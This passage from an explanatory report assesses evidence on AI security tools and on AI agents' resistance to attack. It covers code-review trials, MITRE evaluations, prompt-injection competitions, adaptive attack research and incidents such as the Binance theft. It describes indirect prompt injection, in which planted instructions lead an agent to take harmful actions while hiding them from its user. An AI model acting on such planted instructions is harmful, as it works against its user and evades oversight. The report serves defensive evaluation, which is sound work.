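That price excludes staff time. If checking each finding took half an hour, at an assumed cost of £50 an hour, it would have added about £10,000, before counting the time needed to build the tools or repair the flaws. The 407 findings also include weaknesses that the organisations already knew about and had protected themselves against. The Centre doesn't report how many findings were new or critical, or how many candidates were false alarms, so a buyer can't work out the cost of finding a new, serious flaw.

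AISI ran a smaller trial but described the work in more detail. According to *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in a separate copy of AISI's own cloud-based research platform. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access, and they tried three methods.

| Method | Setting up | Result |
|---|---|---|
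| A coding agent reads the source code | Least effort | Most reports of serious flaws, but many proved minor or unusable, and checking them took the most staff time |
| An agent works alone in the copied platform | More effort | Found a serious mistake that let one user reach other users' data |
| A security researcher directs the agent and approves each action | Most effort | Found the same mistake |

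The method that was quickest to start took the most labour, much as Glasswing's reports took up volunteer maintainers' time. AISI needed its most experienced engineers to separate the important reports from the rest. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, and one model found the serious mistake for under £150. Exploiting it took five linked steps, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it.

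AISI also learned how well its defences detected the agents, which no benchmark could have shown. One basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials.

The Coordination Centre concludes that "the model matters less than how it's used". It bases this on its teams' experience and on AISI research in which many leading and slightly weaker models performed about equally at scanning code. The teams' experience is weak support by itself, because they had different code, people and tools, and a team that did well may have had more flaws to find. The conclusion is also limited to finding flaws in code. In AISI's trial, every model found something worth repairing, but only the most capable models linked several flaws into a complete attack. A buyer who wants code reviewed can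 probably choose a cheaper model and spend more on checking, while one who wants a simulated attack on a network has better reason to pay for the strongest model.

Neither organisation reports a control group, so nobody can say how many of the 407 findings the same staff would have made in the same month with their usual tools, especially since one team gave its models the output of those tools. A fairer trial would split the code at random into halves for a team with AI and a team without it, give both the same hours, and have a reviewer judge the findings without knowing which team made them. Planting a few known flaws first, as in DARPA's contest, would also show what the tool misses, which neither organisation's trial could measure.

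The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes how the Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software of its Coldcard devices, which store bitcoin. The tools missed a serious flaw in how two parts of the software worked together, and thieves exploited it to steal more than $100 million. An AI model wrote the OECD monitor's summary, so its details may be unreliable. The case doesn't show that AI reviews are worse than human ones, since human reviewers may have missed the same flaw.

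### Independent tests of security products

Many buyers can't run their own trials, so they look to independent testers. The best-known programme is the ATT&CK Evaluations, run by MITRE, the US non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue. It covers products that watch an organisation's computers for intruders.

MITRE chooses real groups of attackers, studies how they work, and replays their behaviour step by step against a test network that the product protects. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (Trifiletti) describes separate teams for studying the attackers, imitating them and working out what a product should detect. The 2025 round imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state-sponsored group Mustang Panda, and the attacks extended to cloud services for the first time (MITRE, 2025).

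Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, reports in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* that the round had two detection tests and seven protection tests. One of the protection tests contained only harmless activity, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another because it was too hard to distinguish an administrator's legitimate changes from an attacker's. The harmless test is a useful addition, but one scenario isn't enough to tell whether a product raises a false alarm once in a hundred events or once in ten thousand, and that difference determines how much work the product creates on a real network.

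MITRE publishes results for each step but doesn't rank vendors. *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, from MITRE Engenuity, the arm of MITRE that published earlier rounds, explains that the evaluations are not a competitive analysis and that MITRE examines each vendor's own approach to detection. There is a good argument for this, because a single ranking would hide a choice between products that suit different buyers. In 2025 CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts per attack, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Forrester points out that the first three hadn't necessarily detected less, because their products combine related alerts into one case. A small firm with one person on duty would probably prefer that, while a large security team might want more of the detail.

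The drawback is that vendors do the ranking themselves. The German magazine IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* explains that every percentage in a vendor's advertising was calculated from MITRE's counts by someone other than MITRE. In 2021 one step of an attack could produce several detections, so a careless calculation could exceed 100%. A Forrester analyst told SecurityWeek that a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only favourable results, switched on settings that would be unrealistic in ordinary use, or treated the exercise as a contest. Field Effect (2026) advertises useful detections on 100% of attack steps in the 2024 round. It says it makes no special adjustments for the test, and its press release includes MITRE's warning that results from a controlled test may not reflect performance in production.

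IT-Administrator calls MITRE's evaluation an open-book test. MITRE names the attackers months ahead, and vendors prepare their products for them. Vendors may also change settings during the test, though MITRE marks any detection that depended on such a change. The results therefore show what a product can detect when its vendor knows which attackers to expect. They can't show whether a product has improved, because MITRE changes the attackers and the measurements between rounds.

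The number of vendors taking part in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all announced that they would stay out of the 2025 round, giving similar reasons. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that the decision would free resources for the company's internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) also cited its product and engineering priorities, and Palo Alto Networks said it wanted to speed up innovation "after two years of leading results".

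Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports other explanations for the withdrawals. Charles Clancy of MITRE acknowledged that taking part is expensive, that the test may have become too hard, and that MITRE had let its planning meetings with vendors lapse. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine, noted that MITRE had begun to record how many alerts each product raises. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike called the evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity, though CrowdStrike took part in 2025. Any of these reasons could be true, so a buyer can't tell from a product's absence whether it would have done badly. MITRE promised changes for 2026, and its *RSAC 2026* lists "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results" among them.

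Other testers do grade products. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) covers 14 products tested against 50 attack scenarios, some of which the testers built with AI help. Eleven products reached the 92% needed for certification. AV-Comparatives doesn't name the other three, so a product without the certificate may have failed or never entered. If 92% were a simple count of 46 scenarios out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 81% to 97%, so a product just below the pass mark could easily be as good as one just above it.

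The British testing company SE Labs plans to publish rankings in January 2027 from a new programme called PIVOT. Its testers imitate state-backed and criminal groups and follow each attack to the end, to see whether a product stopped the intruder or only detected it. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined. Palo Alto Networks also earned AV-Comparatives' certificate this year, so its absence from MITRE's 2025 round did not mean it refused all independent testing. PIVOT is not meant to replace a buyer's own trial, according to Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support new testing model* (2026).

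All these tests measure whole products, which may combine AI with human-written rules. They can help a buyer choose a product, but they can't show how much of its performance comes from the AI.

### Can attackers manipulate the AI itself?

Tests of how well an AI resists attack focus mainly on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in something the AI will read, such as an email or a web page. The attacker hopes the AI will follow them instead of its user's wishes.

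The largest published comparison of recent models comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt counted as a success only if the AI took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also gave the user no hint of it. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%), with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

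Even a 0.5% attack success rate can be too high for a buyer, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate, and a 59% chance in 10 attempts at a rate of 8.5%. AISI reports that in an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts, nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 tries.

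Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single exchange, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen. Participants could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, and a real attacker usually has neither advantage. The ranking of models is more useful to a buyer than the rates. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends such comparisons to users choosing a model. It notes that every model failed at least once and that the differences between models did not simply follow capability. A buyer therefore can't assume that the model with the best hacking or programming scores is also the hardest to manipulate.

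### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a defence

Many benchmarks of resistance use a list of attacks written before the defence existed. If a developer adjusts a filter until only 10 of 1,000 such attacks get through, the attack success rate is 1%. But a real attacker wouldn't pick from the list at random. Once one of the 10 had worked, the attacker would reuse it and succeed almost every time until the developer repaired the filter. An attacker could also try something that isn't on the list, which the 1% doesn't cover.

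Adaptive attackers change their approach after each result. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences against fixed and adaptive attacks. Several of the defences that did best against fixed attacks, stopping most of them, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases per model, chosen because the model was vulnerable in them, and the paper reports the most successful attack against each defence. The 50% is therefore a bad case rather than an average, but it is still far higher than the benchmark figure a buyer would have seen.

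Fixed tests may now be nearly useless for comparing the best models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Even Gray Swan's competition, which had run six times by August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, was becoming less useful for distinguishing models. Recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude scored under 1% on attacks carried over from it.

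Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether the problem was solved. They built 100 scenarios and a team of AI agents that shared notes while searching for an input that worked. The agents could reliably manipulate even models that had looked robust in public tests, and every model became easier to manipulate as the attacker became more capable. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, had remarkably low resistance despite scoring high on general ability.

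The experiment may make a buyer's product look weaker than it is, for two reasons. The researchers switched off the protections that surround Gemini in ordinary use. They also tested whether a model sticks to its instructions by asking for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so the results don't reflect a model's ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Neither choice is likely to change their finding that stronger attackers do better. That finding means a resistance score can go out of date even if the product never changes.

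A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence too, because the attack may have been poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence of that name, reports that an existing adaptive method made no progress against most combinations of model and defence. The paper says this "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks. A buyer should look for that kind of statement, and ask a vendor who reports a low attack success rate how many attempts the testers made and whether they could adjust their attacks between attempts.

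### What attackers have done to AI products

The record of real attacks on AI products is much smaller than the body of research. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve agents, finds an extensive academic literature but "relatively few documented operational incidents". Published attacks are often demonstrations. For example, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four that appeared within ten days in July, all by research teams.

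There are some signs that AI agents meet manipulated inputs in ordinary use, and not only from criminals. Google repeatedly scanned an archive of the public web and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The scans count malicious inputs placed on the web and don't show how many agents acted on them. The Hacker News reports that in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud promised to stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, which it had done as a measure against abuse.

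The better-documented attacks exploited ordinary software flaws. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, Garrity counted 28 known exploited flaws in AI products, out of 495 in all software. The products included tools for building models, gateways that connect companies to AI services, agents, and software that automates office work. In one of these products, LangFlow, attackers stole login details and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. CISA had listed neither of the two flaws involved, so a buyer who checked only the government's list would have missed both.

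VulnCheck's own decoy computers recorded attackers using 10 of the 28 flaws in AI products (36%), compared with 61 of all 495 flaws (12%). This suggests that fewer other people are watching for attacks on AI products, and that the count of 28 depends heavily on where VulnCheck puts its decoys. The true number is probably higher.

Competition results and lists of exploited flaws measure different weaknesses. A model could resist every manipulated input in a competition while the program around it had a flaw that let an attacker in. A buyer needs the competition results to judge the model, and the lists of exploited flaws to judge the program and how quickly its maker repairs it.

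*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a registry of 487 records about AI agents, 92 of which were safety failures with no attacker. It also cites a study which found that most of 40 benchmarks test only risks from outside the agent. The paper reconstructs published incidents as controlled experiments, changing one suspected cause at a time to see whether the harm still occurs. This could eventually give buyers the comparison that incident reports lack.

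### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), Binance's partners froze close to half of it within a day, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that North Korea rejected the accusation.

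The attack had begun months earlier. By 20 October the thieves controlled one employee's computer, and they used it together with one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more engineers' machines. Nine days later they reached the system that authorises payments. Because this AI tool belonged to the victim, the case is evidence about resistance to attack and the risks of giving an AI tool wide access, but poor evidence of what AI can do for an attacker.

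The Binance incident is also weak evidence about any particular weakness because Binance's report did not specify what the tool was or how the thieves used it, as HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes. They may have manipulated the tool's input, exploited a flaw in it, or simply used the permissions it already gave to the employee whose computer they controlled. A benchmark of manipulated inputs would be relevant only to the first of these. It is also not known whether the thieves could have reached the other engineers without the tool. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no language model.

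Whatever the method, it mattered what the tool could do. Forcepoint's researchers say more generally that an AI that can only summarise web pages poses little risk, while one that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a valuable target. Before any score or incident exists, a buyer can list what the AI will be able to do and ask what would happen if someone else controlled it.

### What a clean record is worth

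A vendor may point out that nobody has ever broken into its product. That record is stronger evidence the more customers have used the product and the longer they have used it. If *n* customers have each used a product for a year without a break-in, the yearly break-in rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 50 customers that is 6% a year, and for 5,000 it is 0.06%.

This assumes that every break-in becomes known. If only one in ten did, the limits would be ten times higher, at 60% and 0.6%, and a clean record among 50 customers would rule out almost nothing. A widely used product with ten published break-ins among 100,000 customers, a known rate of 0.01%, could easily be the safer choice, even after allowing for unreported ones. Attackers may also have ignored the smaller product because it had few customers worth targeting, and that protection would disappear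 if the product became popular.

More than 43,000 employees of the consulting firm McKinsey used its internal AI platform, Lilli. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that an AI agent run by the security firm Codewall gained full access to Lilli's main database without a login or human help. The flaw had been there for two years, and standard scanning tools had missed it. McKinsey fixed it within a day of hearing about it, and an outside investigation found no evidence that anyone had improperly seen confidential client information. Lilli had been heavily used for two years with no recorded break-in, although anyone who found the flaw could have accessed the database. Codewall sells this kind of testing, and an independent analyst thought the firm had overstated what it demonstrated, but did not think the flaw was trivial.

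### What buyers seem to rely on

There is little direct evidence of how buyers decide, and more of what sellers and testers show them. IT-Administrator finds claims such as "100 percent detection" in advertisements and sales offers. In December 2024, six months before it withdrew from MITRE's evaluation, Microsoft was still promoting its results. Forrester reports that many of the security staff it speaks to struggle to interpret MITRE's results. That suggests some buyers depend on a vendor's or an analyst's summary, though it doesn't show how often a summary decides the purchase.

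The lack of an accepted standard may discourage organisations from buying AI agents. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, writes that many organisations cite this as a reason to delay or abandon agents. It also quotes CAISI's view that security concerns "hinder adoption today" in US government agencies. Both statements are secondhand summaries, and neither shows how many organisations would buy agents if a standard existed.

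Official guidance tends to favour trials over benchmark scores. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model will find and fix real flaws, and is extending its own trial to more departments and to code that isn't public. AISI directs defenders to the NCSC's ten questions to ask before using AI to look for flaws. Test results still influence official advice. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC called for old risk assessments to be revisited after AISI's result on Zero Energy.

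Insurers have the strongest reason to want better figures, because to set prices they need to know how often customers suffer losses and how large those losses are. Benchmark scores provide neither figure. The incident record might eventually provide both, but, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns, the public counts leave out many cases, so an insurer who relied on them would probably charge too little.
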